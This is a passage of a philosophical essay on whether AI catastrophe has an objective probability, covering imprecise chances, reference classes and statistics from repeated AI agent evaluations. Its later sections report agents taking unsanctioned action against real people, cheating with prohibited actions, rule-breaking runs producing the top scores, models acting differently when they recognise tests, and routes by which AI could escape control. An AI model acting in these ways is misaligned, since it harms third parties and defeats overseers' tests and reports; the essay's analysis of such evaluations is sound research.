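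### A frequency that never settles

A process can also lack probabilities even if it runs forever and its results can be counted. One example is a sequence of 1 one, then 2 zeros, 4 ones, 8 zeros, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

| Block added | Total digits | Ones so far | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
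| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each new block is one digit longer than all the earlier blocks combined, which is long enough to keep the share of ones swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. The share is exactly 1/3 after every block of zeros. After every block of ones it is slightly above 2/3, and it gets closer to 2/3 each time.

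Richard von Mises defined a probability as the value that a relative frequency approaches in an endless random sequence. As *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) explains, his theory requires the frequencies to stabilise. The digit one therefore has no probability in our sequence under his definition. The sequence isn't random either, since anyone who knows the rule can predict every digit.

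We can make the sequence random with two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We toss the first coin where the sequence has a block of ones and the second where it has a block of zeros. The share of heads will keep swinging between about 37% and 63%, but every toss has a definite chance of heads, either 0.9 or 0.1. A frequency that never settles therefore rules out a probability in von Mises's sense without ruling out a single-case chance. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the frequency settled, but usually at a value different from the chance at the start.

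No real sequence is endless. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends von Mises's limit as the value we would find if we could repeat the experiment for ever, and allows for frequencies that converge only to within some margin. For our digits the margin would have to be about 1/6 on either side of one half, which is hardly convergence. Stopping early is also risky. Ones make up a third of the first 1,023 digits but two thirds of the first 2,047. Each swing takes twice as long as the last, so the share can seem steady for most of the time that anyone watches it.

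### Chances that are ranges

The engineer Terrence Fine and his colleagues proposed describing such processes with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes the theory that Fine published with Peter Walley in 1982. Their theory gives an event a lower and an upper probability. To estimate the lower one, we keep a running record of the event's frequency, ignore an early part of the record, and take the lowest value in the rest. As the record grows, the part we ignore must also grow without limit.

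For our digits, we could ignore values of the running share before the square root of the current length. With 1,023 digits, we would start at the 32nd digit. From there, the running share ranges from 1/3 to about 0.67, and longer records give nearly the same range. So the lower probability of a one is 1/3 and the upper probability is 2/3.

Lower probabilities don't add up the way ordinary probabilities do. The lower probability of a zero is also 1/3, but every digit is either a one or a zero, so the lower probability of "one or zero" is 1, more than 1/3 + 1/3. When A and B can't both happen, Walley and Fine required only that the lower probability of "A or B" be at least the sum of the lower probabilities of A and B.

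If such a range describes the world, it is an imprecise chance, an objective probability that the facts fix only to within certain limits. Ranges that people use to report their own uncertainty are called imprecise credences. An imprecise chance has no single correct value, so it also differs from a precise chance that nobody knows. Suppose we take a bent coin from a drawer that contains two kinds, one with a 1/3 chance of heads and the other with a 2/3 chance. We may not know which kind we have, but its chance of heads has one correct value, and enough tosses will almost certainly reveal it.

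People could still be wrong about an imprecise chance. If an event's chance is the range from 1/3 to 2/3, someone who puts it at 5% is mistaken, but no fact makes either 40% or 60% the better estimate. Such a probability meets the demand for existence only in a weakened form, and it fails the demand for uniqueness. The range remains even after everyone agrees on how to classify the event, so this failure is not a reference class problem.

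The dome is an extreme case because, if we keep every value of τ, the probability that the mass leaves within the first second can be anything between 0 and 1. Norton considers using the whole set of distributions but thinks it is a roundabout way of saying that the departure is possible. He prefers a logic whose only values are necessary, possible and impossible. In that logic, leaving within one second, leaving within two seconds and not leaving within one second are all possible, and none is more possible than the others.

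### Open outcomes with and without weights

Beatty's unpredictability diagram shows A leading to O or to O′, with no numbers on the arrows. Norton describes the dome's indeterminism in almost the same terms, as a single past that many futures can follow. Beatty's own illustration, random drift, has probabilities, but they come from the genetic model he simulated, not from the statement that A can lead to either outcome.

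An unstable atom fits the diagram and has a precise chance of decaying. A process with an imprecise chance also fits, as does the dome, which has no chances at all. Contingency is therefore compatible with a probability but doesn't guarantee one. Someone who argues that an outcome has no probability because history could have gone either way also needs to show that the possible outcomes have no weights, as with the dome and unlike the atom.

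A process can combine steps that have objective probabilities with steps that have none. Suppose a bell rings only if a fair coin lands heads and the mass on the dome leaves within a minute. The probability that the bell rings is at most 1/2, but the laws set no minimum above 0. If instead either event is enough to ring the bell, the probability is at least 1/2, with no maximum below 1. A single step without a probability can therefore leave the final outcome without a precise probability, even though the laws still limit what that probability could be.

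### What evidence could tell them apart

Norton rejects the usual inference from a stable frequency to a probability in the case of the dome. If we could build many domes and the share of masses that left within ten seconds settled at 30%, most people would conclude that something gave a departure in that time a probability of about 30%. The philosopher Richard Dawid asked what we should infer if a hundred masses all left at exactly 16.8 seconds. Norton answers that if we are certain that Newton's laws are the whole story, the agreement is a coincidence, like twenty blacks in a row on a roulette wheel known to be fair, and we can infer nothing from it about the next dome. If we aren't certain, he says, we should suspect that some other physics is at work.

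The comparison is not quite right. A fair wheel gives twenty blacks in a row a probability of about one in a million, which is why they are surprising, and it gives the next black a probability of one half. The dome's laws assign no probability to a run of identical results or to the next result. In practice, nobody would remain certain of the laws after a hundred identical results, so Norton's second answer is the one that matters. (Dawid's example was part of a wider argument about induction, and Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, defends Norton's theory against it.) Norton also made a joke of the proposal in *The Dome Cam* (2018), which reports that webcams are watching two domes and that neither mass moved in the first 16.8 seconds. The laws allow a mass to stay still for any length of time, so no amount of watching could contradict them.

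We know that the laws supply no weights for the dome because Norton stipulates that they are the only relevant facts. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for a historical process. Blount and his colleagues had no law of nature that gave the rate at which *E. coli* would evolve the ability to use citrate, so they found it by counting. The lack of a theory that supplies a probability is therefore weak evidence that no probability exists.

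Swinging frequencies would also be hard to interpret, because they might come from an imprecise chance or from precise chances that change, as with the two bent coins. Bruno de Finetti, who thought of probability as degree of belief, raised an objection to von Mises similar to Lewis's objection to equating chances with frequencies. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) accepts de Finetti's objection.

A process that runs only once provides much less evidence. If O happens, a hypothesis that gave it a probability of 0.9 does nine times better than one that gave it 0.1, so even one result helps compare two probabilities. But the hypothesis that O had no probability gives no number to compare with either of them, so the result can't count for or against it in the usual way.

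There is a good case for giving a probability to a whole process that runs only once if each of its steps is of a kind that happens often elsewhere, with a steady frequency under similar conditions. If some steps have no such record, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. It would still be unclear whether the range reflects an imprecise chance or only our ignorance of a precise one.

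## Repeated runs of the same AI agent

Running the same AI agent many times from the same starting point is the closest anyone has come to replaying history with AI. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out commands as well as write text. Researchers give the same model the same task in the same simulated environment, record what happens, reset everything and start again. An AI catastrophe can happen only once, but researchers can count how often an agent does harm that nobody asked for, which is one possible step towards one.

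### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and all later probabilities depend on that text. If the text contains a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text.

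If the environment always responds in the same way, the probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Pr(run) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The probability of success is the sum of these products over all successful runs. Wong combined routes to an evolutionary outcome in the same way. An agent has too many possible runs to add up, so researchers estimate the sum by counting successes.

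Repeated agent runs are therefore a good example of a chance set-up in Hoefer's sense. They also largely avoid the main objection to the roulette wheel, that somebody had to supply probabilities for the starting speeds. In an agent run, the model calculates the probabilities, and engineers designed the sampling program to follow them. The program usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic formula, so the outcome is undetermined only relative to a description such as "this model, this task and these settings".

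Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated runs of the same agent vary. They tested three models on 500 software problems, with two control programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how much randomness the sampling allows, and at zero the model should always output the most probable token. Even at zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the problems on one pass and 25.2% on another, because of small differences in how computers round numbers and process requests together.

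Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. Yet the success rate of any one combination across the 500 problems never varied by more than six percentage points between passes. As with roulette, tiny differences could change individual outcomes, but the overall rate stayed fairly steady.

That overall rate is an average over problems that vary widely in difficulty. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt. If every problem had given it the same 34.4% chance, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, so 34.4% was not its chance of solving any particular problem.

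### Three successes in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a completion rate of 6 in 10 for a later saved version of the same model.

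Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A common way to show this is the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of attempts. The square root is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate, and the factor 1.96 makes this a 95% interval. For p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, the solution is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. So the result is compatible with a model that finishes one attempt in nine and with one that finishes three in five. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from 22% to 40%.

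The interval for 6 of 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also finished a second simulated attack that the earlier version never completed, but the results on the 32-step attack don't show this on their own.

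The same problem affects comparisons between coding agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each on one programming task. When they compared combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination.

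A long chain of steps also makes the final rate sensitive to small changes in the success rate of each step. As a rough model, suppose each of the 32 steps has the same probability of success and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then 30% if each step succeeds 96.3% of the time, and 60% if each succeeds 98.4% of the time. An error of two percentage points in each step can therefore double or halve the estimate for the whole chain. The model is too simple, since at 96.3% it predicts an average of 18 completed steps, not the 22 that AISI observed.

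Later results were less ambiguous. In December 2026, AISI published tests on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate, so an occasional failure would still be unsurprising. The low success rate of one generation of models was a poor guide to the next, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the simulation.

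### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access and without some of the usual safeguards. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), but the rate varied widely between models.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
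| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% rate results mainly from how many runs AISI happened to give each model. With the same behaviour, the rate would have been about 21% if AISI had used only Mythos 5, and about 3.4% if it had given all seven models equal numbers of runs. No fact about AI agents in general makes 8% more correct than 3.4%.

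Dividing the runs by model may not be enough either. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that the task had no solution within the permitted limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, though some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. The 43 runs of Mythos 5 therefore mix at least two situations that may have different rates. Splitting them further would make the runs within each group more alike but leave fewer runs in each.

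The rate also depends on what counts as an event. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found attempted cheating in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's test runs and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's across its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating meant any out-of-scope or prohibited action that served the task, a broader category than action against real people. Sol's 12.6% and 2.9% rates don't conflict, because they measure different things in different tests.

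The July runs weren't fully independent, because some agents left material on the public internet that later agents found and used. Runs that began after the material was posted started under different conditions from the first run, just as the second draw from Pólya's urn is made from different contents. The usual intervals assume independent runs, so they would make the July rates look more precise than they are.

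### The same training with a different seed

All of these counts start with a finished model, but training is also partly random. A number called a seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, and changing the seed can produce a model that behaves differently.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how further training affects the safety of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on two collections of harmless questions and answers, repeating each training five times with different seeds. They then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with a crime.

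The extra training substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. The largest gap was for a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap may come from random sampling of the answers, because one unchanged model also got different scores when the researchers tested it repeatedly.

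A seed can also affect whether a behaviour shows up at all. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, investigated emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure computer code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds, and compared the results. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The other seven showed no significant effect. (The text of the paper says six, but its table lists seven.)

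The three mixed results somewhat overstate the difference between seeds, because an effect counts as present only if it is statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, but only the second difference was significant. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often the training would produce a misaligned model.

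Variation between training seeds matters more for a released model than the average across seeds suggests, because every user gets a copy of the same trained model. Training is like the die roll that selects an urn in Rosenthal's comparison, and every user then draws from that urn.

Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that does something dangerous in 2% of runs, and the other half produce a model that never does. The average rate is 1%. If a thousand runs each had an independent 1% chance, at least one dangerous run would be practically certain. But if all thousand runs use the same released model, the probability of at least one is only about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the model is the safe kind. If it is the dangerous kind, there will probably be about 20 dangerous runs. The 1% average is correct for a single run of a model with an unknown seed, but treating a thousand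 runs of one model as independent 1% chances gives the wrong probability.

### From test runs to deployment

Counts like these can support a probability for a component event in a fixed set-up. For example, they support the claim that a particular version of Mythos 5, on AISI's networks and with those safeguards off, takes unsanctioned action in very roughly a fifth of runs. Someone who put that probability at one in a million would almost certainly be wrong about a fact. It is difficult to infer from that set-up how likely such action is when people actually use the model.

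An agent's rate of misbehavior can change greatly with the task. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of copies of one model played several games in which they could make commitments and then break them. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in OpenAI's measurements of browsing and office tasks. This is useful evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't establish the rate of harmful actions in hacking tests with the safeguards off.

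Results can change over time even when a task looks the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested agents that had to improve a program for predicting flight delays, and the main test used flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain.

A behaviour that is rare in tests can be common among the results people use if it helps a run look successful. In that experiment, 10 of the 312 runs (about 3%) broke the rules about using data, but those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that picked the best-scoring of ten runs, without checking for violations, would choose one of those seven about 20% of the time.

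Simulated networks also differ from real ones in ways that affect how likely an attack is to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several for Zero Energy, the network with the 100% success rate, including its lack of a security team and its older software updates. A fault in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

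When many copies work at once, the expected number of events equals the rate for one copy times the number of copies only if interaction between them doesn't change that rate. The July runs show that it may. Copies that can read one another's work might spread a harmful approach, or one copy might detect and report another. Testing copies in isolation doesn't measure either effect.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests, and takes harmful action in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 5% of all other runs. The measured rate will be (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.4%. If it never mistakes deployment for a test, the rate in deployment will be 5%, and running more tests will only make the 1.4% estimate more precise.

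A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic describes separate incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually connected to the internet. A model that believes its actions have no real effects might do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI can't yet say when its own agents understood that they were affecting real people, so it isn't clear whether the rates measured in the July tests apply to agents that know their actions have real effects.

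Human actions affect both what agents do and what happens afterwards. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents in the July tests how they could and couldn't use the internet, and a clearer instruction might have lowered the rate. People outside the Institute spotted the most serious attempt and stopped it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The probability of harm is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. The 122 runs provide much less evidence about the second probability than about the first.

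People also change the set-up once they learn the rate. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert and is now adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The July rates therefore come from conditions that the Institute doesn't intend to repeat. In Hoefer's terms, an agent's behaviour in a fixed test is like the flip of a coin, while decisions about safeguards, monitoring and release are more like the decision to flip it. Running the agent again gives a better estimate of its behaviour in the test, but doesn't show how often people would make those decisions.

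## AI catastrophe as a single event

Researchers can't rerun the world of 2026 and count the catastrophes, the way they can run an AI agent a hundred times from the same starting point and count what it does. They usually look instead for past events that resemble the arrival of very powerful AI and see how often those ended badly. But they have to decide which past events are similar enough, and different choices give very different probabilities.

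### Which events to compare it with

The logician John Venn described this reference-class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). A man of fifty may also be a smoker, a Londoner and a cyclist, and each of these groups has its own death rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. When two classes overlap and give different rates, he thought there was no formal rule for choosing between them and the only remedy was to collect figures for the overlap.

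Superhuman AI would be both a new invention and a newcomer more capable than the species already here, and no earlier case was both.

In his 2023 essay *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff nevertheless tried to collect the relevant reference classes. He asked how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction by 2070, which is narrower than AI catastrophe because it leaves out a permanent loss of control. These are his fifty-year figures.

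| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
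| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's priors (probabilities before more specific evidence) ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, based partly on the share governments and corporations control today. These estimates ranged from 5% to 60%.

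Choosing a class doesn't settle the number either. For newly dominant species, the ordinary average is 6.69%, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high values, is 0.52%. (For current AI systems, the essay gives a geometric mean of 0.139%, which is above the top of the range and so must be a mistake.)

The figures for inventions show how little the historical record contributes. Freitas-Groff began with a standard prior, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a probability of

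0.5/(n + 1).

With 81 inventions this is 0.61%, the bottom of his range, and with 7 it is 6.25%, close to the top. A flat prior would give 1/(n + 2) instead, which is 1.2% for 81 inventions, about twice as much. The result depends on the prior and on how many inventions once seemed threatening, because the record contains no extinctions. The record could hardly include one, since nobody would be left to record it.

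A common complaint is that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side insisting on the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. Someone who thinks mainly of what humans did to other animals, for example, should be more worried than someone who thinks of asteroids. That seems a fair defence of the exercise as a starting point, which is all he claims for it. But the spread of figures could mean either that there is one correct probability for which all these classes are poor evidence, or that there are only the separate frequencies, with no further fact about which of them applies to AI.

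### Probabilities that need a condition

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference-class problem, usually treated as an objection to identifying probability with frequency, also arises in some form for the main alternatives. If probability is a ratio of equally possible cases, somebody must choose how to divide up the cases. If it is a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, it changes with the evidence. A propensity may depend on which features of the situation define the set-up. Even degrees of belief face the problem once we require them to follow known frequencies or chances. A theory can avoid the problem by leaving out where probabilities come from, but Hájek argues that it then doesn't explain why they should guide anyone's decisions.

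Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B)/Pr(B),

which makes sense only if B has a probability of its own. Hoefer's decision to flip his coin, for example, may have none. If the conditional probability comes first, the man of fifty has one probability of death given that he smokes and another given that he cycles, and neither has to be *the* probability of his death. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question of which condition to use when making a decision.

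The same approach allows catastrophe to have an objective probability given that someone builds superhuman AI, even if there is no objective probability, not even zero, that someone will build it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 40% if someone builds it and 1% if nobody does. Without a probability that someone builds it, the overall chance could be anything from 1% to 40%, but both conditional figures would still be facts that people could get wrong.

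### A probability for everything, from physics

Some philosophers think physics already assigns a chance to an event like this. Weslake's *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism* examines the boldest proposal, David Albert and Barry Loewer's "Mentaculus". It combines the basic laws of physics with two assumptions. One is that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). The other is a standard probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles that could underlie any given large-scale state.

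In principle, we could calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe by taking every arrangement of particles that fits both the present large-scale state of the world and its low-entropy beginning, weighting each according to the distribution, and using the laws to work out how each would develop until 2100. The chance of catastrophe would be the total weight of the arrangements that lead to one. Human decisions need no special treatment, because companies and governments consist of particles too.

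Weslake mainly objects that the theory has passed tests only in thermodynamics, the science of heat and entropy. He considers a rival that uses a set of distributions, all of which give the same thermodynamic predictions as the standard one but differ on nearly everything else. The rival predicts melting ice just as well, but gives no definite probability to most other events. It would presumably give AI catastrophe a very wide range of probabilities, like the imprecise chances of Walley and Fine.

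Albert replies that physics should also account for everyday regularities, such as spatulas usually being in kitchens rather than bathrooms. He argues that the Mentaculus does so because, given the world's history, people put spatulas away on purpose. Weslake answers with a story about powerful aliens who keep moving spatulas into bathrooms and leave no trace. The story is compatible with a low-entropy beginning, and nobody has shown that the Mentaculus makes it improbable. Another reply, from Loewer, is that any objective probabilities from outside the theory would either follow from it or contradict it, and a contradiction would undermine its explanation of thermodynamics.

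Loewer's reply has some force, because the same arrangement of particles determines both how an ice cube melts and who wins an election. But ice melts under a huge variety of probability distributions over such arrangements, so we can't learn from melting ice which distribution gives the right odds for the election. At present, the Mentaculus gives a reason to think AI catastrophe might have a precise chance, but no usable evidence about what that chance is.

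Hoefer raises a different doubt. Physics, applied to the exact state of the world each morning, might typically give the 09:37 train a 30% chance of being late, even if the train was late only 15% of the time over all of history. He sees nothing to rule this out, because a theory can fit the pattern of microscopic events very well and still be wrong about a small collection of trains. In that case he would use the 15%. We could discover such a mismatch for trains, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

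### Chance at the level of companies and governments

If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact present state of the world settles whether there will be an AI catastrophe. Many philosophers have concluded that its objective chance would then be 0 or 1. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) quotes Karl Popper's view that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism", and notes that Lewis agreed.

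In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) argue that chance depends on the level of description. They represent a history as a path through a set of possible states. A history is indeterministic if, at some point, its past allows more than one continuation. Whether it is indeterministic can depend on how finely we describe the world, as with Beatty's populations.

For example, suppose that four exact states of the world all fit the description "three companies are racing to build superhuman AI, and one has just paused". Two of them lead to catastrophe and two do not. Each state, specified down to its particles, has only one future, but the description in terms of companies is compatible with either outcome.

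One objection is that this openness is only ignorance about the particles. List and Pivato reply that we can separate chance from ignorance at every level. Someone who hasn't heard about the pause is ignorant of a fact about companies, which they could learn from the news. But even knowing every past and present fact about companies would leave two futures possible. Any probability that remains is then a chance, because there is nothing left to learn at that level.

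This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that such a probability exists. Two states out of four don't make a probability of one half, just as the many possible futures on the dome didn't determine a probability of motion starting within a second. List and Pivato say that the set of possible histories records only what can happen, and that chances, where they exist, are additional facts. They also require laws at the relevant level to determine the chances. Nobody has found laws that determine how often companies in such a race lose control of their systems. List and Pivato's theory therefore allows AI catastrophe to have a chance even in a deterministic world, but whether it does depends on whether the behaviour of institutions is regular enough for such laws to hold.

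If AI catastrophe has an objective probability, it may have more than one. Its probability given all the facts about companies could differ from its probability given only the facts about nations, and both would be objective. A unique probability would therefore require specifying the level of description as well as the event.

### The whole state of the world

A propensity theorist can try to avoid choosing a reference class or level. In his later work, Popper tied a propensity to the complete situation at the time, and others have extended this to the state of the whole universe. An AI catastrophe would then have a single objective probability, given everything about the present. *The propensity theory* (2007) also claims to solve the reference-class problem, by drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality.

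Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, asks what it could mean to say that an outcome has a primitive propensity. If the propensity is 0.4 in one world and 0.55 in another, the difference can't be how often the outcome occurs, because propensity theorists accept that any finite series of results is compatible with either value.

Some have suggested that the difference lies in the share of possible futures that contain the outcome. Hoefer objects that an infinite set of futures, like Wong's range of histories, needs an added weighting. He also repeats an objection that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the horizontal-vertical problem. If we picture time as a tree growing upwards, the suggested chance is the proportion of branches with the outcome in a cut across the tree. But the actual world follows only one branch, and it is unclear why that proportion should tell us what to expect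 along it.

The philosopher Ned Hall replies that chances are a further ingredient of reality, and that the concept of chance includes the requirement that it should guide belief. Hoefer thinks Hall asserts this when he ought to show it. A propensity theorist could add that physics has other basic quantities, such as electric charge, which we understand through their role in successful theories rather than through a definition. This helps with radium, because quantum theory and counts of decaying atoms together give its propensity to decay a well-tested value. It helps much less with AI catastrophe, because no theory supplies a value for the propensity of the whole world, and no series of results can test one, since the whole state of the world never recurs.

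### Chances that cover only some events

Hoefer's theory assigns chances to only some events. For example, the 09:37 train has a chance of being on time if its arrivals look random and their distribution stays stable over months or years, or changes slowly in a regular way. If the train is nearly always late on Fridays and the rest of the pattern keeps shifting, the theory probably doesn't assign a chance to its being on time, although anyone can still calculate how often it was.

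AI catastrophe has no pattern of arrivals, but Hoefer allows chances for rare events in two other ways. First, a roulette wheel with 234 slots that is spun only once in history still gives each slot a chance of 1/234, because the wheel resembles other roulette wheels in the relevant ways. Second, chances can follow from other chances by the rules of probability. If every step towards a catastrophe had a chance given the steps before it, the catastrophe would also have a chance.

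AI catastrophe doesn't seem to resemble other cases closely enough for the first route to work, as the table of reference classes shows. The second route is more promising for an agent's behaviour in a fixed test than for a government's decision to regulate or a board's decision to release a model.

Critics can object that Hoefer draws no sharp line between a real chance and a mere frequency. He admits this, but points out that vague concepts can still have clear cases. It is more troubling that his chances depend on the pattern of events across all of history, including the future. Whether AI catastrophe has an objective chance today could then depend on how many similar technologies people build in later centuries. Hoefer accepts this kind of dependence, but he also warns against applying chances to events so large that they would alter the patterns the chances rest on. Human extinction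 would be a small event on the scale of the universe, but it would end the record of human behaviour, from which any chances of human decisions would have to come.

All these philosophers can agree that history could have gone differently, so the contingency of an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself settle which of their views is right. But the different forms of contingency affect how stable any probability of catastrophe could be.

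### Decisions that might have mattered

Whether an AI catastrophe occurs may depend causally on particular decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

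Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 3% with that release and 2% without it. Saying that the decision mattered then means comparing two chances, as Blount and his colleagues did with early and late bacteria. If OpenAI was equally likely to decide either way, the chance before the decision was 2.5%. If its decision had no probability, the chance beforehand was a range from 2% to 3%. The more such a decision changes the chance of catastrophe, the wider the range. If the release had raised the chance from 2% to 60%, the range would have been 2% to 60%.

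Any one decision matters less when other routes lead to the same outcome. By December AISI was publishing test results for a later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and other companies were releasing models too. A delay of a few weeks could affect whether a catastrophe happens by the end of 2026 but make hardly any difference to whether one happens by 2100, unless people used the time to learn something important.

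In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break a catastrophe into steps: a dangerous process has real effects, spreads widely, escapes every attempt to stop it, causes damage on the scale of civilisation, and leaves no way to recover. The possible end points are extinction, permanent disempowerment, and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They say each step needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They also warn that blocking one route to catastrophe doesn't block the others.

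If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Catastrophe by any one route would require every safeguard on it to fail, so one working safeguard would close that route. But closing one of the three would lower the total only to 9.8%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, because the same weak institution might be responsible for stopping all of them.

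### Sensitivity without fine mixing

A small cause, such as one engineer noticing a strange result the day before a release, might also decide the outcome. On a roulette wheel, similar sensitivity to small changes in speed makes the probability of red stable, because the result alternates between red and black as the speed increases, and the speeds are smoothly distributed.

There is little reason to expect the same of AI catastrophe. More time spent testing a dangerous system probably makes a catastrophe less likely across most of the range, rather than alternately more and less likely with each extra hour. This is closer to the bowl with two wells, where the probability depends on how the releases are spread around a single ridge. The smooth spread is doubtful too, because developers choose how long to test partly based on what they think will happen, like a croupier trying to avoid red.

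Some facts can't mix the outcomes because they stay the same however small accidents turn out. One is how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Suppose it is either fairly easy, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1% across a wide range of small accidents, or extremely hard, in which case the chance is 80%. Averaging these to 40.5% would describe someone's uncertainty about the difficulty, not the chance of catastrophe.

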